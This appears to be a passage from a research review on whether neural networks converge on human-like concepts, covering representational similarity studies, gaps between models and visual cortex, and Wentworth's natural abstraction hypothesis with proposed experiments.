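Models can also agree about things that have little to do with concepts. The correlation between their similarity tables was 0.31 for lists of made-up words, not far below the 0.38 for lists of real words. When one model read "the president advised the doctor" and the other read "the doctor advised the president", agreement barely fell, although people would consider these different events. But some of the agreement does depend on meaning, since it fell from 0.43 to 0.18 when the change affected logic, for example from "nobody" to "a person".

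### Why agreement between models is not enough

Even very strong agreement between two models says surprisingly little about how well both of them match people. Suppose the similarity tables of models A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and A's table has a correlation of 0.4 with the human one. B's correlation with people must then lie between

r_AB × r_AH ± √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_AH²)]
= 0.9 × 0.4 ± √(0.19 × 0.84)
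= 0.36 ± 0.40,

which is from about −0.04 to 0.76. B could be unrelated to people or match them nearly twice as well as A does.

A correlation works like the cosine of an angle. A correlation of 0.9 puts models A and B about 26° apart, and a correlation of 0.4 puts A about 66° from people. B can lie in any direction from A, so its angle from people can be anywhere from about 40°, if it lies towards them, to about 92°, if it lies away from them.

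The range depends heavily on how closely the models agree:

| Correlation between A and B | Lowest possible match between B and people | Highest possible match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | −0.57 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | −0.04 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The first row uses the broad agreement that Wu and Khosla found. At that level of agreement, B's match with people could be almost anything. If the models agreed perfectly, B would match people as well as A does, at 0.4, and both would differ from people in the same ways. Convergence between models would then make their match with people more uniform without improving it.

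Agreement between models is more informative when one of them matches people well. If A had a correlation of 0.9 with people instead of 0.4, B's correlation with people would be at least 0.62. These are only mathematical limits, and real models probably aren't spread evenly between them. Experiments are needed to find out whether models that agree more with each other also agree more with people.

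### Dimensions that many image models share

Mahner and colleagues provide the most direct evidence in their study of 162 image models. They showed each model 22,248 pictures, 12 for each THINGS concept, and broke down the model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions, much like those of the THINGS embedding.

They then paired each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model and measured how similar the pictures' values were on the two dimensions in each pair. A dimension's universality is its average similarity to its partners, corrected for chance by shuffling. The scores ran from almost zero to 0.54, so even the most universal dimensions fell well short of the 0.84 agreement typical of repeated analyses of the same model.

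People could usually make sense of the universal dimensions. Raters looked at the pictures with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what the pictures had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, the pictures showed the same kind of object or had some other meaning in common, and sometimes they also looked alike.

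Parameter count and ImageNet accuracy were almost unrelated to how universal a model's dimensions were. Controlled comparisons found little effect of other factors:

- Among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet, the type of architecture made no significant difference.
- Models trained on the larger ImageNet-21K were no more universal than similar models trained on ordinary ImageNet.
- Seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data had unusually similar scores.
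- Training with or without captions on the same pictures made no significant difference.

Some of these comparisons are too small to rule out an effect, such as the one on captions, which had only nine models. The training task also mattered when it was narrow. Among ResNet-50 networks that each learned a single visual task, those that recognised objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those that learned tasks such as removing noise. A network trained only on faces scored about half as high as similar networks trained on varied objects. So no single factor explains universality across ordinary image models, but a model seems to need reasonably varied training to develop it.

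Models with more universal dimensions better predicted both people's THINGS choices and activity in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques (r = 0.74). Mahner and colleagues also split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half predicted 42% of human choices and the other half 37% (chance is 33.3%). The shared dimensions are therefore more human-like than the rest, but still not a close match, because both halves fall far below the noise ceiling of about 67%.

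The link also seems to hold in the other direction. Eight of nine models became more universal after extra training on human similarity judgments. This is better evidence than a correlation across ready-made models, because the comparison is between versions of the same model.

These results differ from those of Huh and colleagues, who found that more capable image models were more alike. The two studies measured similarity and capability differently. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours and defined capability as performance on many visual tasks, while Mahner and colleagues compared dimensions and used only ImageNet accuracy. A model could improve at other tasks and agree more with other models about neighbours without either change showing up in the second study.

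The shared dimensions may also reflect human choices as much as the structure of the world. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their models were built for tasks people find useful and the pictures show everyday objects. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a structure but reject the conclusion that it belongs to a deeper level of reality. They point out that all the data come from human activity on Earth, so the structure could be specific to human brains or surroundings. Models might then agree with people because both depend on the same human categories.

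The monkey recordings weaken this objection a little, since monkeys don't learn from captions or category labels. But a model that matches monkeys doesn't necessarily match human concepts. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) reports that monkeys can apply many distinctions, such as animate versus inanimate, to new pictures but fail on distinctions that depend on culture. They behave more like networks trained only on images than like people.

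### Where models and visual cortex still differ

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault takes convergence as the default and asks where it fails. His post *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis does not hold exactly for brains. If it did, neuroscientists could simply wait for better models. The post accompanied a published debate with Bing Wen Brunton about whether models that predict brain activity also help to explain it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes the exchange.

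One gap is that image networks account for only about half of the variance in the responses of inferotemporal neurons, and Mineault notes that scores have hardly moved in ten years. Mineault concludes that image models and brains are not converging, citing the decline that Linsley and colleagues reported and the plateau that Gokce and Schrimpf found. That may be too strong, because Gokce and colleagues later found that scores rise considerably when the regression is fitted to more brain data, so part of this gap could close without any change in the models.

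However, better predictions of brain activity wouldn't be enough to answer this question. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers then used each model to create pictures meant to control how strongly a monkey's neurons fire, and this harder test revealed differences between the models.

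Mineault's second gap concerns geometry. Most studies use a network to predict neurons, but in 2026 Muzellec and Kar used neurons to predict a network's units and found this harder. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* explains that a high score in one direction doesn't show that the two are alike, because a network can predict brain activity well even if brain activity predicts the network badly. Mineault interprets the result to mean that networks represent many features that the brain does not, including some fragile ones that don't help with new pictures.

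Recordings from a limited number of neurons could also make the reverse prediction harder. But Muzellec and Kar found that neurons predicted adversarially trained networks better than ordinary ones. A shortage of neurons would affect both kinds of network, so it can't easily explain that difference. The difference fits Mineault's interpretation, because adversarial training discourages fragile features.

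This gap is compatible with Chen and Bonner's finding that networks and brains share a small set of dimensions. Mineault suggests that their method mostly detects directions along which vectors vary a lot, and that networks have many more dimensions along which they vary only a little. Mahner and colleagues' results suggest that the differences extend beyond such minor dimensions. Among the 50 dimensions they extracted from each model, those specific to one model contributed about as much to its similarities as the universal ones.

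## What do these trends imply for the natural abstraction hypothesis?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different learners, including humans, come to use the same concepts because of how the world is structured. It covers people directly, while the Platonic representation hypothesis is about models and covers people only with an extra assumption. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a capable model should have a concept of a dog whether or not anyone trained it to resemble people. Some of the trends with scale fit this prediction, but most of the evidence comes from models that learned from human labels, captions or text.

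### What matters far away

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the hypothesis in a series of online posts. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) starts by observing that most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it. A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but its rotation angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

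The air in a room is an everyday example. A full description would list the position and velocity of every molecule. Collisions between molecules amplify the smallest uncertainty, so this information soon becomes useless for prediction. The total energy and the number of molecules stay the same, and these determine the temperature. A person deciding whether to wear a jumper and a thermostat controlling the heating both need the temperature, and neither could use the positions and velocities of individual molecules.

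In *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) apply the same reasoning to a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves, because noise wipes out those effects before they reach the mouse. The same would be true of an animal with quite different goals. Learners with different goals may therefore form similar concepts, because only a few facts about distant things are useful to any of them.

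### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made the idea precise. They consider two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and a summary Λ that a learner infers from them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation,

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ),

which means that once a learner knows Λ, neither part provides any further information about the other. The second is redundancy,

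H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0,

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. This means that either part is enough to work out Λ.

Temperature meets both conditions for two well-separated patches of air. A thermometer gives the same reading in either patch, and once the temperature is known, knowing about the molecules in one patch doesn't help predict those in the other. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* also applies the conditions to dogs. Seeing a few dogs is enough to learn what dogs are generally like, and after that, knowing the details of one dog helps little in predicting those of another.

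Suppose one learner uses temperature as its summary, and a second uses some other summary that accounts for everything the two patches have in common. Each patch reveals the temperature, so temperature is one of the things they have in common, and the second learner's summary must contain it, though it may contain more. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a concept recoverable from every such summary must be recoverable from each patch alone, which is the redundancy condition. This follows because the complete state of either patch is itself such a summary.

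The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this. The same side nearly always wins both times, so knowing the first batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the second winner, compared with one bit for a single fair flip. By the theorem, a learner who knows only the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

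But the theorem assumes that the two learners make the same predictions about the two parts and divide the world into the same parts. It also doesn't show that training a neural network produces natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect this to happen often, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for what the parts share, which suits a learner with limited capacity. They present this as intuition, so there is still no theorem showing that learners in general will find these concepts, a gap that Chan, Lang and Jenner had pointed out two years earlier.

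Chan, Lang and Jenner also object that this kind of mathematics doesn't account for how a learner stores information. An encrypted message contains everything in the original, but it is useless without the key. A model could contain a human concept in a similarly unusable form. Linear probes are a stricter test because they find only information that is easy to read out.

Another objection is that the answer depends on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Their positions share information, since each reveals which side the other is on. But the same system can be described by the particles' midpoint and the distance between them, and these may share no information. Physicists use both descriptions. One possible reply is that physical influences travel from place to place, which makes it natural to divide the world by location.

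The theory doesn't predict which concepts an image model should learn until someone specifies the parts across which information must be redundant. Wentworth and Lorell use the colour of a bicycle as an example of redundancy, because almost any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle reveals it. A small patch may also reveal texture, but it rarely reveals the bicycle's shape. So if the parts are patches of one photograph, the redundant features are mainly colour and texture, which image networks tend to rely on more than people do. If the parts are views of the bicycle from different angles, its shape is redundant too.

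### What each claim predicts

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple summaries exist | A few variables are enough to predict most effects of a system far away | Good predictions usually require a great deal of fine detail |
| Different learners find them | Unlike learners come to share a concept once each has enough capacity and relevant data | Capable learners with similar experience form different concepts |
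| Human concepts are among them | Human concepts are recoverable from capable models, including those trained without human labels or text | Recovery stays poor, or gets worse, as such models improve |

Chan, Lang and Jenner add that natural abstractions have to be roughly discrete. A learner could track a gear's rotation speed and its temperature, or it could track some weighted sum of the two. The weights can vary continuously, so there are infinitely many such sums. The hypothesis says that most learners track rotation speed and temperature separately. Without this claim, two learners could have nearly the same information and still divide it into incompatible concepts. None of the theorems that Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed shows that natural abstractions are discrete.

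The hypothesis does not predict that alignment with people will keep rising with scale. Chan, Lang and Jenner note, for example, that someone who has never seen snow may have no concept of it, but will form one after seeing it a few times. If models learn in a similar way, alignment should improve until they have enough capacity and data to form a concept, and then level off. The small effect of parameter count among competent image models fits this account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that size has little to do with human-like concepts.

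### Having a concept and giving it weight

The hypothesis is about which concepts a learner has, but similarity judgments also depend on how much weight the learner gives each one. Suppose a person and a model both have the concepts "red" and "food", and each has to pick the odd one out from a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine. The person picks the fire engine because they give more weight to food, while the model picks the banana because it gives more weight to colour. The model is marked wrong on this triplet even though it has both concepts.

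Low zero-shot alignment is therefore compatible with the hypothesis if a linear probe can recover the concepts people use, as it roughly can with the large image/text models. Failure to recover human concepts from very capable models would be evidence against the hypothesis. The plateau in probed scores is not clearly such a failure, because the best models score close to an embedding fitted directly to people's choices.

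The image generator Stable Diffusion is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It can draw most everyday objects, yet linear probes recover human similarity judgments from it much less well than from CLIP. The model may still have human concepts in a form that a linear probe can't recover, but people would then find them harder to identify and use.

Successful recovery has limits as evidence too, as the gear shows. Suppose a model tracks only two mixtures of rotation speed r and temperature t:

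s = r + t and d = r − t.

A linear probe can recover the rotation speed exactly, since r = (s + d)/2, although the model never uses r by itself. Accurate recovery shows that a model and people have much of the same information, but not that they divide it into the same concepts, which the claim about discreteness requires.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes a stricter test, in which part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active for examples of the concept and if removing or changing it affects the predictions that depend on the concept. Activity alone can mislead because, if basketballs are the only orange things in a set of pictures, a direction that seems to represent basketballs may represent orange instead. VGG-16's "animal" dimension, which also picked out cages, may be a similar case.

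### Does the training matter too much?

An image model's training data and training task usually affect how closely it matches people more than its size does. This seems to count against the hypothesis, because all these models learned about the same world. A defender can reply that the models were trained on different parts of that world and for different tasks. We wouldn't expect a network trained only on faces to form a concept of a canoe, and the hypothesis is only that each learner uses some of the natural abstractions.

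This is a reasonable reply, but it can excuse almost any mismatch. To be testable, the hypothesis has to specify in advance which learners it covers. According to Chan, Lang and Jenner, Wentworth's working answer in 2023 was "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". That would seem to include brains and neural networks, so large differences between networks trained on the same pictures remain a problem. Weighting explains some of these differences but not all of them, since networks with the same architecture and training pictures can still differ by several points after probing.

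*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker claim that fits these results better. Learners may converge on concepts because they face similar pressures in similar surroundings, just as sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs came to look alike despite their very different ancestors. If so, the match could disappear when the architecture or training changes, and a model trained for a different purpose might not become more human-like however large it gets. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) is even more sceptical and argues that many systems do not converge on the same abstractions.

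The reversals among very accurate image models are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than they may seem. Once a model outperforms people, its errors can become less human-like even if its concepts don't. The reversal for distorted patches began at a much lower accuracy, but it shrank after fitting to human judgments, so part of it comes from how the models weight their features.

A bigger problem for the hypothesis is that networks use reliable features that people ignore. Freiesleben describes a well-known case in which noise too faint for people to notice makes a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. Earlier experiments suggest that such errors often come from features that do predict the category. For example, a classifier might recognize sweaters by a typical texture, while people rely on shape. Freiesleben concludes that networks learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates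 that far more of the useful ones are non-human than human.

The natural abstraction hypothesis allows for models to learn some concepts that people don't use, since people need not use every natural abstraction. But it also says that learners draw on a fairly small common set. If human concepts are only a few of a vast number of equally useful ones, the world favours them much less than the hypothesis suggests.

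### Models that learn from people

The match between language models' concepts and people's is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because these models learn from text that people wrote, so their concepts aren't independent of ours. To predict what comes after the word "dog", a model has to learn a good deal about how people group dogs with other things. It would learn this even if the grouping were purely a human convention.

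Image models have a milder form of the same problem. CLIP learns from captions, and classifiers learn from categories that people chose. Even models trained without labels usually learn from photographs in which people chose the subject and placed it near the middle. ImageNet's makers also selected its pictures to illustrate named categories.

After probing, however, the label-free network SimCLR matched people on THINGS about as well as an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same architecture, so a network can acquire much of the information that people use without labels. This is some of the better evidence for the hypothesis, but other label-free networks did several points worse, and captions seem to improve the match further.

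Wentworth and Lorell also appeal to how children learn words. A baby can learn a word from a handful of examples, so it must already have a good idea of what words are likely to mean. There are about a million ways (2²⁰) to sort 20 objects into those a word applies to and those it doesn't. Each yes-or-no example can at best halve the possibilities, so three examples are enough only if the baby began with about eight candidates.

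This is good evidence that people share a small set of likely concepts. But people also have the same kind of brain, and children learn words from people who already have the concepts. As Chan, Lang and Jenner point out, similarities between human minds are weak evidence about minds in general.

### Do concepts become alien beyond human level?

Chris Olah expected models to become easier to understand as they improve, but only up to a point. Hubinger (2019) describes this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, based on conversations with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In this view, very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to form proper concepts and use muddled ones instead. More capable models have clearer concepts. Olah's example was InceptionV1, an image network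 from 2014, which is easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. Around human level, Olah expected models to start becoming harder to understand again, because their concepts would stay clear but become increasingly alien to people.

In the comments on the post, Olah called it "a pretty accurate description" of these views. Asked about AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go far better than any person, Olah speculated that it must have concepts human players lack, but hoped that people could still learn them with effort. "Alien" here seems to mean increasingly hard to learn, but not impossible. Hubinger suspects that the decline depends on who is studying the model, and that a person with help from AI might still understand models that are well beyond human level.

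Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, found the evidence thin. Researchers mostly didn't know how image networks built their seemingly human-like concepts. When researchers searched freely for pictures that strongly activate a single unit, the results often looked like nothing recognisable. He also noted that a simple concept can still be hard to find, just as neuroscientists can't identify a person's concepts from the wiring of the brain.

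Later results support parts of this picture. Several measures of how closely models resemble people or monkeys rise with model accuracy and then level off or fall, much like Olah's curve. But some peak while models are still much less accurate than people.

Mahner and colleagues' study of shared dimensions is closer to what Olah had in mind, because they asked people whether they could make sense of what the models represent. More accurate models did not have more of the widely shared dimensions, which people understood best, although one might expect them to if better models had clearer concepts. This is only modest evidence against the rising part of the curve, because ImageNet accuracy is a narrow measure of capability.

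The predicted decline in human-likeness remains largely untested, because most of the comparisons use everyday objects, which people already understand well. If models form alien concepts, they are more likely to do so in subjects where they know more than people do.

### Is there a fixed set of human concepts?

To test whether models approach human concepts, we need to know which concepts are human. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this definition, the set of human concepts changes over time. Nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago, and people 100,000 years ago probably had rich concepts about hunting that nobody now understands. A new idea from a Go program would become a human concept as soon as one player could explain it.

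This raises the old philosophical question of whether human concepts follow natural kinds, which are categories, such as the chemical elements, that exist regardless of human purposes. If they do, other learners have a reason to form the same concepts. Freiesleben leaves open the possibility that human concepts are only social conventions, in which case a model could understand the world very well without them.

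The hypothesis is compatible with new concepts. It requires different learners to form similar concepts of the same things, which they can do even as new things appear. Chan, Lang and Jenner think that cars are probably as natural an abstraction as trees, even though people invented them. Similarly, once smartphones exist, a learner that encounters enough of them has good reason to form the concept.

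A concept can also stay the same when people's understanding of it changes. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that "temperature" kept its meaning through two radical changes in the surrounding theory, although scientists discovered new facts about it and defined it in new ways. This fits the theorem about natural latents well. If an old theory's concept is a natural latent, any new theory that makes the same predictions and fully explains the link between the same parts of the world must contain it. But temperature is an unusually favourable case, and many everyday concepts have no comparable scientific theory behind them.

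The doubts are more serious for concepts that depend on culture. In the THINGS comparisons, image models captured food and animals well but did badly on royal objects and sports. This would be expected if only some human concepts are natural. It could also mean that ImageNet, which many of these models learned from, has too few pictures of them. A single alignment score mixes both kinds of concept, so a model could have all the natural ones and still fall short of the ceiling.

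### Experiments that would help decide

The most useful test would involve capable models that have learned nothing from human labels, captions or text. Researchers could train a series of such models on video, ideally from cameras that nobody aims at interesting things, and fit the same kind of linear probe to each. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that human concepts will become about as easy to recover from the best of these models as from models trained on captions. If convergence depends on similar training, recovery should instead level off at a point set by the training objective. The label-free DINOv3 models, which range widely in size, would be a good place to start, although their training images show what people chose to photograph.

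Learning speed could test whether concepts are discrete. Researchers could teach a model trained without labels a human category, such as "tool", and an arbitrary category of the same size, then count how many examples each requires. The arbitrary category should be just as visually coherent, because otherwise the human category might be easier to learn only because its members look more alike. If models still needed fewer examples for human categories, and this advantage grew as models became more capable, it would support the idea that the world favours human concepts in particular.

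To meet Freiesleben's stricter standard, researchers would also have to remove a recovered concept from a model and check that the model gets worse at tasks that depend on it. This test is necessary because a probe can recover a concept that the model never uses.

Simulations avoid human influence. In 2021, Wentworth planned to simulate physical systems in detail, calculate which information matters far away, and see whether the results look like familiar human concepts. The next step was to train different learners in those simulated worlds and check whether they find the same summaries. Wentworth hoped this would eventually lead to a "thermometer" for abstractions, a tool that could find the natural concepts in any environment.

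In 2023, almost two years after Wentworth announced his project on the natural abstraction hypothesis, Chan, Lang and Jenner found that nobody had yet run a major test of it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full-time. Most of the relevant evidence therefore comes from researchers who were studying something else, such as human vision or the brain, and had little reason to keep human labels and text out of their models' training.
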